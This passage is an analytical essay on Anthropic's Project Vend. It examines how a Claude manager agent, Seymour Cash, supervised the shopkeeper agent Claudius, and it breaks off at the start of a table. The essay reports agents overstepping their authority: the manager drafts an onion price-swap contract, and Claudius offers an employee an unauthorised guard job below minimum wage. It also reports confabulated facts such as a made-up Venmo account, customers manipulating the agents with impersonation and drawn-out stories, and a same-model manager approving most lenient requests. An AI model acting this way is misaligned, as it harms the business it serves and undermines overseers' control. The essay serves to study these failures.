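# How the AI manager in Anthropic's Project Vend handled its shopkeeper's mistakes

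## The shop, the shopkeeper and the manager placed above it

Project Vend is an experiment, begun in spring 2025, in which Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shopkeeper, named Claudius, was an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts over many steps without a person prescribing each one. Claudius worked alone at first and lost money, partly because customers could talk it into discounts. The two companies then placed a second Claude agent above it as manager, with the name Seymour Cash and the title of CEO, to keep the shop's finances in order.

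Judging whether the manager did so requires looking at particular exchanges between the two agents, and knowing something about what each agent could do and what people did behind the scenes.

### How an order reached the shelf

The shop grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs released in February 2025 to test how well a model could run a vending machine business. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Petersson recalled that the first real-world version took about three days to build, and Backlund said it reused nearly all of the simulation's code. They had expected Claudius to study sales figures and choose snacks. Instead, Anthropic's staff used Slack, the office messaging service, to order whatever they could think of, most famously cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal.

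Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first of two reports under that title, appeared on 27 June and covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine, gave it a starting balance, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write emails, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

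Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* includes the transcript of a video in which Anthropic staff walk through an order for Swedish sweets. The customer writes to Claudius on Slack. Claudius searches for the product, emails wholesalers about supply and cost, and quotes a price. If the customer agrees, Claudius places the order and the wholesaler ships the goods. Claudius then asks Andon Labs for physical help, and someone from the company collects the parcel, brings it to the office and loads the machine. Claudius messages the customer, who picks up the sweets and pays.

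In the first months, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without giving Claudius any sign of it, and the email tool could not send real email. In *What Is Claude?*, the New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus says that routing supplier messages to Andon's staff was a precaution that turned out to be justified.

People did the physical work throughout and also checked purchases. Anthropic later gave Claudius a web browser but no means of payment, so the agent still had to go to a human before buying anything. Human staff reviewed the purchase requests and stepped in when the agent got stuck, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) shows how much this check could matter. At an Andon machine whose site the report does not name, customers made a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon employee and persuaded the agent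 to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No laptops were lost, because a person had to confirm the final purchase.

So the shop did not always carry out the bad deals its agents agreed to. The agents' dealings with suppliers went through a human, but the published accounts mention no comparable check before Claudius cut the price of something already in the fridge.

### What went wrong when Claudius worked alone

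Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it let many others use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. On one day in April, Lewis-Kraus reports, cube sales cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent. A member of Anthropic's own testing team got $200 out of Claudius by pretending it had promised a discount earlier. Claudius also confabulated, meaning that it presented claims as fact though nothing in its records supported them. For a time it told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. Pointing out a mistake did not help for long. When an employee asked why the shop offered a 25 per cent staff discount if nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed, announced a plan to abolish discount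 codes, and within days was offering them again.

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (18 December 2025), says the manager should fix two of these failures, the indiscriminate discounts and the free items. One of the manager's example targets dealt with sales at a loss. Neither report expressly gives the manager the job of catching invented facts. The video comes closest, when a remark about how bad the agents were at spotting what was weird leads directly into the decision to divide the labour and give Claudius a boss.

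### The manager's job

Petersson gave the clearest explanation for adding a manager in the Latent Space interview. Claudius was trained as a helpful assistant, and helpful assistants tend to say yes when someone asks for a free item. Andon Labs therefore wanted another agent to keep track of Claudius, and prompted that agent "super hard" to be capitalistic and always put profit first. Neither company has published the prompt, so this description relies on Petersson's recollection.

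Seymour Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a format many companies use that pairs each goal with a number to measure it. Anthropic gives two examples, "you must sell 100 items this week" and "aim to make zero transactions at a loss". Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic created for messages between the agents, where the two also discussed business strategy.

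The manager's power to approve decisions matters more for judging it than its targets do. The evidence for this power is a message, printed by Anthropic, in which Seymour Cash gave Claudius two "key rules": "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." If margin has its usual meaning of profit as a share of the selling price, an item that cost the shop $10 had to sell for at least $20. Anthropic does not state the approval rule in its own words. It is also unclear whether the software blocked decisions until the manager answered or whether the rule was only an instruction that Claudius might not follow.

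Claudius sent Seymour Cash a large number of requests. In many of them, it asked to treat a customer leniently, for example with a discount, a refund or store credit. Seymour Cash granted these lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests Claude, described the relationship a little differently to CBS News. He said the manager and shopkeeper "negotiate" and eventually settle on a price to offer the employee. That sounds more like two parties looking for a price both can accept than a superior with a veto. Both descriptions may be accurate at different times.

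Claudius was supposed to talk with employees while Seymour Cash looked after the long-term health of the business, but the separation was loose in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a diagram published by Anthropic that links the manager over Slack to both the other agents and human staff. In at least one case, Seymour Cash itself wrote to an employee to propose terms for an onion contract. The manager could therefore make promises to a customer as well as rule on those that Claudius wanted to make.

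Two other changes came in alongside the manager. Orders had been arriving in more Slack threads at once than a single running agent could handle, so Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches, each concentrating on its own thread and sharing some memory with the rest. To customers it still looked like one shopkeeper. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts. Anthropic also added new tools and stricter procedures in the same period, so it is hard to credit any change in the shop's results to the manager alone.

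Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model but differed in their instructions, their tools and the messages they had received. This arrangement carries the risk of a shared blind spot, a kind of error that both agents miss, for instance because one model produces the judgements of both. A manager with such a blind spot may ratify an error, meaning approve it despite having the task and the power to stop it. It may also amplify the error, by repeating it in a stronger form or adding to it. To correct Claudius, Seymour Cash would have to doubt something that the same model had found reasonable in the shopkeeper's role.

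### When the manager arrived

Phase one usually refers to the period when Claudius worked alone, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In phase two it had new tools and a manager, and the models were Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Petersson recalled phase one as using Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's report from the time gives 3.7 and is the better source. Anthropic warns that the phases were not cleanly separated, because it kept changing the setup throughout.

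Neither company has said when Seymour Cash started work. The June report does not mention a manager, only that Andon Labs had improved Claudius's tools since the first phase. Claudius held a vote to name the new manager, which must have taken place by mid-August. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* (2025), dated 16 August, mentions in its introduction a ballot in which one person claimed to represent 164,000 Apple employees, and Petersson later said this happened during that vote.

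Seymour Cash's printed message also helps date the manager's work. It sets a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter and reports $2,649.20 earned so far, so if the agents used calendar quarters, the manager was working sometime between July and September. The message also calls that day's revenue of $408.75 "208% of target", which implies a daily target of about $196. At that rate, the shop would need a little over sixty days to earn the $12,287.25 the message lists as remaining, which points to the end of July. This is a guess about how the agent calculated its daily target, and its sums should be treated with some caution, since $15,000 less $2,649.20 is $12,350.80, not $12,287.25.

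Andon Labs' safety report, published on 28 August, describes a CEO agent that had already worked alongside two other agents "for months". If the CEO agent was Seymour Cash, the manager started work around June or early July 2025.

### Where the evidence comes from

The CEO agent in Andon Labs' report was very probably Seymour Cash, but this is an inference, since Andon Labs did not identify it. The report draws on seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with six different models among them, and Andon Labs anonymised the examples and cut some conversations. Only one deployment had a hierarchy, with two agents running daily operations under a CEO. Where the report names a model for these agents, it is Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic was using in phase two. The CEO agent also often used the word "empire", and the printed message from Seymour Cash ends with a call to build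 one. The shop's name does not confirm the match, because "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business, also appears in the output of an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

Because of that overlap, readers could mistake other agents' fabrications for Claudius's. The most elaborate ones in the safety report came from OpenAI models, so they are not evidence about Claudius or Seymour Cash. An agent on GPT-5 described a non-existent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept up the story through several rounds of questioning. Agents on gpt-oss-20b made up a four-person pricing team, with names, and a safety inspection document.

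The main source on the manager's conduct is Anthropic's December report, which consists of selected messages, a few totals and the company's own interpretation. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and Andon Labs also had an interest because Anthropic was one of its early customers. Both companies published plenty that embarrassed them, which is some evidence that they were candid but not that their examples are typical. Backlund told Latent Space that the team skims the logs, occasionally has models go through them, and is "probably missing some things".

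The only detailed outside account of the manager at work is by Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, whose article To Vima republished. Anthropic lent the newspaper a shop for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 with no manager. After about a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as manager. Stern could read the private chat between the shopkeeper and the manager, which no other outsider is known to have done. But almost seventy journalists had access to the shop's Slack channel, and several were trying hard to break the shop, so Stern saw the manager under unusual pressure.

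No complete log of the agents' channel is public, either from the newsroom or from Anthropic's offices. A published exchange can show that the manager did something once, but the only evidence of how often it did so is Anthropic's totals, which cover only discounts, giveaways, refunds, credits and approvals of lenient requests.

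## Discounts, refunds and store credits: what the manager approved

After Seymour Cash became Claudius's manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, according to Anthropic's December report. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which customers can spend in the shop later.

Anthropic says that refunds and credits took the place of discounts. That goes slightly further than the totals, which show that discounts fell while refunds and credits rose. Anthropic's report includes none of the individual requests, so readers can't check whether customers who would once have got 10 per cent off now got all their money back. The company was unimpressed by the change, because a discount gives up part of the price and a refund or credit gives up all of it. It had also changed the models, tools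 and procedures, and it concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

Anthropic does not give the counts behind these changes, or say whether the comparison is with phase one alone or adjusts for growth. During phase two the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, so the agents presumably handled more orders. If Anthropic compared simple counts, some of the extra refunds may come from the extra orders, and discounts per sale would have fallen by more than 80 per cent.

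### Eight approvals for every refusal

Seymour Cash, the manager, refused more than 100 of Claudius's lenient requests and approved about eight times as many, or more than 800. If the manager started work around the beginning of July and Anthropic counted requests up to its report of 18 December, the total of more than 900 comes to about five a day.

An approval rate depends on which requests reach the manager as well as on how strict the manager is, so a high rate doesn't show that the manager is a rubber stamp. Suppose customers ask Claudius for 100 discounts a month, and it used to grant them all. Now that it has a manager, it expects some refusals, so it turns down 80 customers itself and passes on the 20 with the best case. The manager approves 18 and refuses two. That is nine approvals for every refusal, a slightly more lenient record than Seymour Cash's, but discounts have fallen by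 82 per cent.

Claudius had a reason to hold requests back, since the manager had told it not to price anything below a 50 per cent margin, but neither company has published evidence that it held any back. It is also possible that Claudius forwarded nearly every request, the manager approved nearly all of them, and discounts fell for other reasons. Anthropic mentions two: better prompts for Claudius and customers who had grown tired of pressing for deals. Determining which happened would require knowing how many customers asked Claudius for a favour and how many it refused without consulting the manager.

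A single refusal could also prevent many discounts. In the video that Learning Library transcribed, an Anthropic employee recalls persuading Claudius that they were the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a code that gave their followers 10 per cent off. When someone bought an expensive item and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. Other employees then began to pose as influencers too. If a manager had refused the first code, it would have recorded only one denial but prevented every discount given through that code, as well as the free cube. So a little over 100 refusals could have prevented a larger number of discounts, especially if some of them concerned codes.

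The approval count also covers only the requests Claudius sent, so it would miss any discount given without asking. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists discounts given against explicit instructions as a common mistake across its vending machines. If the manager's approval rule was only an instruction, Claudius may sometimes have cut a price without asking. The same report says that in months of working under a CEO agent, no operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep one of the CEO's decisions. This suggests that Claudius respected refusals, but it doesn't show that Claudius always asked.

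### What a refund costs compared with a discount

The cost of a favour depends heavily on its type. Take an item that cost the shop $10 and sells for $20.

| What the shop does | Money it keeps | What it paid for the goods | Result | Shortfall against one full-price sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the item at full price | $20 | $10 | $10 profit | none |
| Sells it at 10 per cent off | $18 | $10 | $8 profit | $2 |
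| Refunds the full price and lets the customer keep the item | $0 | $10 | $10 loss | $20 |
| Sells it at full price, then gives a $20 credit that the customer spends on a second one | $20 | $20 | no profit or loss | $10 |

A full refund costs the shop ten times as much as a 10 per cent discount, so a manager that refused nine customers the discount and then gave a tenth customer a full refund would have left the shop no better off than if it had given all ten the discount.

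The cost of a store credit is harder to work out. The credit costs the shop nothing until the customer spends it, and nothing at all if the customer forgets about it. When the customer spends it, the shop hands over goods that cost $10 and takes no money. If the customer would not otherwise have bought a second item, the credit costs the shop only that $10. If the customer would have paid for the item anyway, the shop also loses the $10 profit on that sale, so the credit costs $20, as much as the refund.

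Refunds vary too, and Anthropic's total does not separate the kinds. If a customer returns an unopened item, the shop can sell it again. If the item never arrived and the shop never paid for it, the refund only gives back money the shop had no right to keep. One of the new tools in phase two may have made this second, harmless kind more common. It let Claudius create payment links and collect money before placing an order, which protected the shop from customers who ordered something and then did not pay. But when a prepaid order fell through, the shop had to give a refund that would not have been needed if the customer had planned to pay on collection. Some of the tripling could therefore reflect a change in when people paid.

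Andon Labs says its staff carried out refunds manually, so neither agent could send money back by itself. The company does not say whether staff ever questioned a refund the manager had approved.

### Whether the savings outweighed the refunds

With the earlier counts, anyone could work out whether the manager's changes saved the shop money. Let D, G, R and C be the numbers of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before the manager arrived, and let d, g, r and c be the average cost of one of each. Discounts fell by 80 per cent, which saved 0.8D of them at a cost of d apiece. Giveaways fell by half, which saved 0.5G at g apiece. Refunds tripled, so for every earlier refund there were two more, and credits doubled, so for every earlier credit there was one more. This gives:

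**Change in losses = −0.8Dd − 0.5Gg + 2Rr + Cc**

A negative answer means the shop lost less on these favours than before. The formula assumes that the average discount, giveaway, refund and credit each cost the same before and after, and that Anthropic compared periods of similar length or adjusted for the difference.

Anthropic has not published any of the eight quantities, and the changes could have left the shop better or worse off. As an invented example, suppose the shop sold only the $20 item, and each refund cost it $20 and each credit $10. Suppose also that it had earlier given 100 discounts of 25 per cent, at $5 each, and 20 free items, at $10 each. The manager's cuts would save $400 on discounts and $100 on free items. If the shop had earlier given only two refunds and two credits, the increases would cost $80 and $20, leaving it $400 better off. If it had given 20 of each, the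 increases would cost $800 and $200, leaving it $500 worse off.

Leaving giveaways and credits aside, at these prices one earlier refund for every ten earlier discounts would have been just enough to cancel the savings on discounts. If the typical discount was 10 per cent, like the influencer's code, one refund for every 25 discounts would have been enough.

Refunds may have been rare at first. Anthropic's June report lists discount codes, prices lowered after they were quoted and free items among Claudius's failings, but doesn't mention refunds or store credits. If R was close to zero, tripling it cost the shop little, and the manager probably saved the shop money. However, the June report covers only about a month, and the earlier figures in the comparison may include later weeks.

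The averages are as uncertain as the counts. Claudius's giveaways ranged from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and one bogus claim of a promised discount cost it $200. Mistakes with store credit could be far larger. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1 and offered one customer $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but the customer told it to recalculate, and it agreed to $50,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the shop received nothing.

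Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, though the shop would have lost money only as the customer spent the credit. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. Andon Labs does not name the site or mention a manager in the exchange, so the incident is not evidence of what Seymour Cash would have approved. It does show that one bad credit can cost more than thousands of ordinary discounts, so we can infer little about the cost of credits from a doubling in their number.

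The totals for discounts and giveaways are consistent with a manager that corrected Claudius, although better prompts and less insistent customers may also have helped. The totals for refunds and store credits suggest the opposite. When customers kept the goods and had no real grievance, the manager was approving a more expensive form of the same generosity that Anthropic had installed it to restrain.

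### How a refusal became an exception

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space how the manager, Seymour Cash, came to approve so much. Seymour would start out as a tough CEO who kept track of the margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should have a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. As they kept talking, the two would eventually agree on whatever they were discussing.

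Backlund was describing a pattern from memory in an interview published in 2026, and he paraphrased the agents. His account doesn't establish how many of the roughly 900 requests went this way, but it fits the approval rate, and he had read the agents' messages.

In this account, Claudius gives the manager a reason to exempt one customer from the margin rule, without disputing the rule itself, and the manager accepts the reason. The strictness of such a rule in practice depends on how carefully someone checks the reasons for exceptions, and Backlund mentions no check. The manager heard about the customer's difficulties from Claudius, which had heard about them from the customer.

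Some customers made such stories up, or at least told them to test the agent. In the August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said Claudius had usually resisted dramatic appeals, such as a claim that a grandmother had been kidnapped and would die unless it complied. But it gave a free bag of crisps to someone who claimed to be very poor and to have lost their food stamps. Backlund added that Claudius was fairly good at resisting a trick that came in one or two messages, but always believed a story that somebody built up over ten or more.

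Those remarks concern Claudius and its customers, but they suggest a weakness in the approval process. A patient customer would first persuade Claudius, which would then present the customer's story to the manager as fact. The manager would see a short case for leniency without the long conversation behind it. It might have caught the trick by asking how Claudius knew the customer was in trouble, or by messaging the customer directly, since it could reach staff on Slack. Neither Backlund nor Anthropic describes the manager doing either over a discount or refund.

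Each exception may have seemed reasonable on its own. A human manager might well approve a discount for a customer whose order had gone wrong. But customers who want a favour usually give a reason, and Claudius could pass that reason on to the manager with every request. If a sympathetic reason was enough for approval, the manager was applying its margin rule mainly to customers who didn't offer one.

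Backlund said the manager was "very strict in the beginning", which could mean at the start of each conversation, or in its first weeks before it softened over the months. His example supports the first reading. The August interview gives some support to the second, because the manager was fairly new then and Backlund described it as "very, very focused on profits" without mentioning exceptions. A monthly breakdown of refusals would help to settle this, since a manager that softened over time would have refused a larger share of requests early on, but Anthropic gives only the overall figure.

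The pattern also makes the approval count harder to interpret. Suppose the manager refuses a request, then approves it after Claudius explains the customer's situation. If Anthropic counted every reply, this exchange added one denial and one approval, and some of the 100 denials lasted only a few messages. If it counted only final decisions, the denials stood, but the total leaves out each time the manager first refused and then gave way. The pattern may also explain why Andon Labs saw no operations agent defy a CEO decision, since Claudius had little need to defy the manager if it could get a refusal reversed.

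The price negotiation that Logan Graham described to CBS News leaves more room for the manager to reduce a discount without refusing it. Suppose a customer wants the $20 item for $12, Claudius takes the request to the manager, and the two settle on $18. Anthropic could reasonably count this as approving a lenient request, even though the manager saved the shop $6. If many approvals were compromises like this, the discounts given under the manager were smaller than the earlier ones, and the shop saved more on them than the formula's 0.8Dd.

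Graham did not say which agent usually conceded more. In Backlund's example, only the manager changes its position. Compromising on price also doesn't help with a full refund, because the customer gets everything back.

### The "Build the empire" message

The manager also stated its aim in the message that set out its two key rules, on CEO approval and the 50 per cent margin, which ended with "Build the empire". That phrase probably came from the manager's instructions, since Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the manager had been prompted to build a vending empire and to be an "evil, super efficient CEO".

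The message's quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and its margin rule make sense together. A revenue target alone would reward Claudius for selling $15,000 of goods at or below cost. With a 50 per cent margin on everything, the same sales would leave at least $7,500 after paying for the stock. But in the message the manager judges Claudius's success only by revenue, and praises its "excellent execution" on that basis. The message gives no figures for profit, costs or the money going back to customers.

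The margin rule also restricts discounts but not refunds or credits. The $20 item that cost $10 has a margin of exactly 50 per cent, the minimum allowed. A 10 per cent discount lowers the price to $18 and the margin to about 44 per cent, which breaks the rule. A full refund costs the shop ten times as much as that discount, but it leaves the selling price at $20 and so does not break the rule. Refunds still need the CEO's approval, but the message does not limit the number or size the manager may approve. A manager that followed these rules to the letter would refuse discounts but could still grant refunds and credits, which is the pattern in Anthropic's totals. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, and one message is weak evidence for it, but it would account for the shift without assuming that the manager ignored its own rules.

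The line headed "Priority" suggests the same thing. In it, the manager told Claudius to monitor quotes for tungsten "for urgent service recovery". Service recovery means making amends to a customer after something has gone wrong, often with a refund or credit. So on a day when the manager was demanding discipline over prices, its stated priority was to make amends to someone who wanted tungsten, the metal behind some of Claudius's worst losses. That may have been good business if the shop had let the customer down, but it also gave Claudius an accepted reason to ask for leniency.

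The manager correctly calculated progress at 17.7 per cent of the target, but it gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 when the correct amount, based on its own figures, was $12,350.80. The stated gap would be right if the shop had earned $2,712.75, so the manager may have mixed totals from two different moments or just subtracted badly. The $63.55 error would not have changed what Claudius needed to do, but the manager was supposed to be better than Claudius at this kind of bookkeeping, and both of the numbers it needed were in the same message.

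Sales figures suggest that the 50 per cent rule did not hold across the shop. The Decoder, describing a chart in Anthropic's report, puts the profit on the most popular product, an Anthropic-branded stress ball, at over 40 per cent, which may be below 50 per cent. The shop lost 50 per cent on each hat carrying its own name. The hats came from Clothius, the merchandise agent, and the printed message gave the rule to Claudius, so the manager may never have applied it to them. If "all financial decisions" included Clothius's, either the manager approved hats that sold at a loss or nobody asked it. Anthropic says only that the hats were very cheap and that it is not entirely sure why.

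## The onion contract and the security guard: offers the agents had no right to make

Anthropic's December report also describes two offers the agents made that, unlike the discounts and refunds, had little to do with running a shop. The manager drew up a contract that amounted to a bet on the price of onions, and Claudius tried to hire an Anthropic employee as a security guard.

### The manager's terms for the onions

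A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would immediately fix a price for a large order of onions to be bought in January. One ordinary way for a shop to do this is to estimate the cost of the onions, add its profit and quote a price, then buy and deliver the onions in January.

Anthropic reports that neither agent saw a problem with the request, and it prints the terms that the manager sent to the engineer. Under these terms the shop would not supply any onions. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of them directly from a wholesaler in January. If they cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. At 65 cents a pound the onions came to $260, so:

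**Shop's gain or loss = 400 × ($0.65 − January price per pound)**

The table compares this with an ordinary sale under the manager's own rule of a 50 per cent margin. Onions expected to cost 65 cents a pound would have to sell for $1.30 a pound, or $520 in all.

| January price per pound | Engineer pays the wholesaler | Payment under the manager's terms | Shop's profit on an ordinary sale at $1.30 |
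|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays shop $60 | $320 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays engineer $60 | $200 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays engineer $260 | $0 |

Under the manager's terms, the engineer ends up paying $260 whatever happens to the price of onions. The shop takes on all the risk and charges nothing for it. If 65 cents is a fair guess, the shop should break even on average, before counting the work. The most it could gain is $260, if onions became free, while its possible loss has no upper limit.

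The contract earns no margin because the shop sells nothing. A manager that cared about the purpose of its pricing rule would have turned the contract down, even though the rule arguably does not apply to a deal without a sale. It could also have quoted $1.30 a pound, twice the wholesale price. The engineer would probably have refused, and the shop would have been no worse off.

Contracts like this make sense for some businesses. An onion farmer, for example, can hedge, or offset, the risk of losing money on a crop with a contract that pays out if the price of onions falls. The shop had no onions, so the contract could only add a new risk.

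The contract's terms were also weak. The manager listed two suppliers but had a price range for only one, 50 to 80 cents a pound, and took the midpoint, 65 cents. Nothing in its message suggests that the range was a forecast for January. The message also doesn't define the "actual price" that would decide who paid. If it meant whatever the engineer paid, the engineer had no reason to look for cheap onions, since the shop would cover everything above 65 cents. The manager planned to get exact quotes from both suppliers before fixing the price, which might have produced a better number but would have left the shop with the same risk.

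The manager praised the engineer's "innovative contract approach", so the idea of exchanging the difference may have come from the engineer or Claudius, in messages that Anthropic did not publish. Either way, the manager supplied the quantity, price and payment terms, and called the price lock "brilliant". It also suggested using the same kind of contract for other bulk purchases, which would have repeated the error on a larger scale.

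The human checks on the shop might not have caught the contract in time, because staff reviewed what the agents wanted to buy, and under these terms the shop bought nothing. The first sign of trouble could have come in January, when the shop would already have owed the engineer money.

### Whether the Onion Futures Act applied

Another member of staff told the agents that the contract would violate the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and the manager cancelled it. Anthropic agrees with the objection and describes the Act as a law that "very specifically bans contracts of this nature", but the text of the law makes that doubtful.

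A futures contract is a standardised agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Traders buy and sell these contracts on an exchange, often without intending to handle the goods. In the 1950s onion futures were a major business on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Two traders cornered the city's onion market in 1955, then bet that the price would fall and flooded the market with onions. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to 10 cents by the following March.

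In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Tieken* (1959), the federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois traced how Congress came to ban onion futures. In 1955 Congress gave a regulator limited powers over the trade, but prices kept swinging. A House committee then found that futures trading might not affect the average price over a season but had a "direct and pronounced effect" on prices over short periods. It also found that few growers could afford to do much hedging, so the market was of limited use to them. Congress decided that regulation had failed and banned the trade. The exchange sued, arguing among other things that its business was lawful and useful, but the court upheld the Act.

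The ban is now in the U.S. Code under *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), a title that reflects a 2010 amendment extending the ban to cinema takings. It forbids contracts to sell onions for future delivery that are made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". Breaking it is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000. *Hold the Onions, Please!* (Grinder and Cooper, 2021) likewise describes the Act as a ban on trading onion futures on organised exchanges.

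So the Act would cover the manager's contract only if the two sides made it on a board of trade or under a board's rules. The definitions in the U.S. Code make that hard to argue. A board of trade is an organised exchange or other "trading facility", which means a system where many participants can trade by accepting offers open to many others. The definition expressly leaves out systems that only let two parties negotiate a deal by exchanging messages, which fairly describes an engineer and an AI agent agreeing terms on Slack. An older, broader definition, still in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1996), included any association of people in the business of buying or selling a commodity. It might have been easier to argue that the shop counted under that definition, but it is no longer the law.

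The engineer's original request was probably lawful if the shop was going to deliver the onions, because the current definitions exclude sales of physical goods for later delivery from "future delivery". Lawyers call such a deal a cash forward. *Commodities Forwards Before Dodd-Frank*, a guide by the law firm Burr & Forman, quotes an appeals court that defines it as an individual agreement, neither standardised nor traded on an exchange, to buy or sell an agreed quantity at an agreed price and future time.

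The manager's terms removed the shop's delivery from the deal and left only a payment that depended on the price. That looks more like a swap, an agreement in which two parties exchange payments based on the value of something without transferring the thing itself. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates both futures and swaps. Its *Agricultural Commodity Definition* (2011), issued after Congress rewrote the law on swaps in 2010, left the ban on onion futures in place but concluded that "onion swaps would seem to be permissible". The wording is cautious, and no court ruling on a contract like the manager's has come up in connection with the case, but the CFTC's conclusion counts against Anthropic's reading.

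The contract may still have been illegal under a different rule. A provision reproduced by FindLaw bars anyone except an "eligible contract participant" from entering a swap outside a designated exchange. An individual generally qualifies only with more than $10 million invested, or more than $5 million if the swap protects against a risk the person already has. Unless the engineer had that much invested, they could have broken the law by accepting the manager's offer. The staff member who objected was therefore probably right to stop the contract, but may have cited the wrong law.

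### How the manager responded to the objection

The manager apologised for its "initial overreach" and promised to focus on lawful help with bulk orders. It accepted the legal objection as readily as it had accepted the contract. Anthropic doesn't mention either agent looking up the Act, which is only a few lines long, before the offer or after the objection.

Backing down did no harm here, because the contract was bad for the shop and cancelling it cost nothing. But the printed part of the apology mentions only "regulatory risks", not that the shop could have lost money on the contract and could not have made a profit. A manager that had learned only to avoid onion futures might have offered the same terms on potatoes, which the 1958 Act does not cover.

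The exchange also does not show whether the manager could tell a sound objection from an unsound one. A customer who invented a law might have been able to talk the manager out of a good deal just as easily, though Anthropic does not describe anyone trying it.

### A security guard at $10 an hour

The security guard case started when a member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that they had seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing because it wanted to message the thieves and demand payment. Checking its stock would have been a more sensible reason to ask, since it did not know who the thieves were and had no way to find out.

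Claudius apparently took the report at face value. It had a better inventory system in phase two, so it could have tried comparing the recorded stock and sales with what was left in the fridge, perhaps by asking someone at the office to count the items. That would have given it some idea of whether anything was missing and how much the missing items had cost. Anthropic does not describe any such check.

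Claudius then asked the person who had reported the thefts to become the shop's security officer, and began to negotiate an hourly wage. It offered $10, which Anthropic says was well below California's minimum wage, so the offer was unlawful as well as unauthorised. Even at that rate, it made little business sense. The manager's "Build the empire" message implied a daily revenue target of about $196. At a 50 per cent margin, that would leave about $98 after paying for the stock, and a guard working eight hours would take $80 of it. To cover this wage, the guard would have to prevent the theft each day of goods that cost the shop $80 and would sell for $160. The report of several people taking snacks gave no reason to think that losses were anywhere near that high.

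Again, a second member of staff noticed the error and pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius backed down and replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway…", which Anthropic calls passing the buck.

If the manager had to approve all financial decisions, Claudius may have meant to agree on a wage before asking for the manager's approval, much as it could discuss a discount with a customer first. But in Anthropic's account, the need for approval comes up only after the objection, so until then the employee had no evident reason to think the offer was provisional.

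Anthropic does not report any action by the manager before or after the objection, and Claudius may never have sent the manager the proposal. So this case is evidence of how little the approval rule restrained Claudius when it made an offer, but it does not show whether the manager would have approved a guard. The manager's high approval rate for lenient requests is not much help, since those requests concerned customers' money, not wages. The onion contract is a closer comparison because it also involved an unfamiliar commitment to a member of staff, and the manager responded by writing the terms.

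Claudius's reply also missed part of the objection. The member of staff had said that Claudius was not authorised to employ people, and Claudius answered as though the manager's consent could fix that. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has said that Seymour Cash could hire anyone. If it could not, its approval would not have authorised the appointment either.

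## Overnight messages: how the two agents inflated each other's claims

A manager has to judge its staff's claims as well as their requests. In phase one, Claudius sometimes stated things as fact without support. Anthropic and Andon Labs have published two exchanges between the agents, and one passage of the manager's reasoning, that give some idea of what happened to such claims after Seymour Cash arrived.

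### The gym membership proposal

In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs printed an exchange between its CEO agent, very probably Seymour Cash, and one of the agents that ran daily operations. The second agent was probably Claudius, since they were discussing gym memberships and not merchandise. A customer, called Ross in the report, had suggested that the shop stock gym membership cards.

The operations agent replied that it was researching a partnership with Fitness SF, a local gym chain. It still had to find the right contact, and to find out the bulk price of day passes and whether the company could get a discount. It was also looking for a "customer-funded partner", a phrase it did not explain. It then made a forecast, and the manager responded to nearly every part of the message.

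| Operations agent | Manager | What changed |
|---|---|---|
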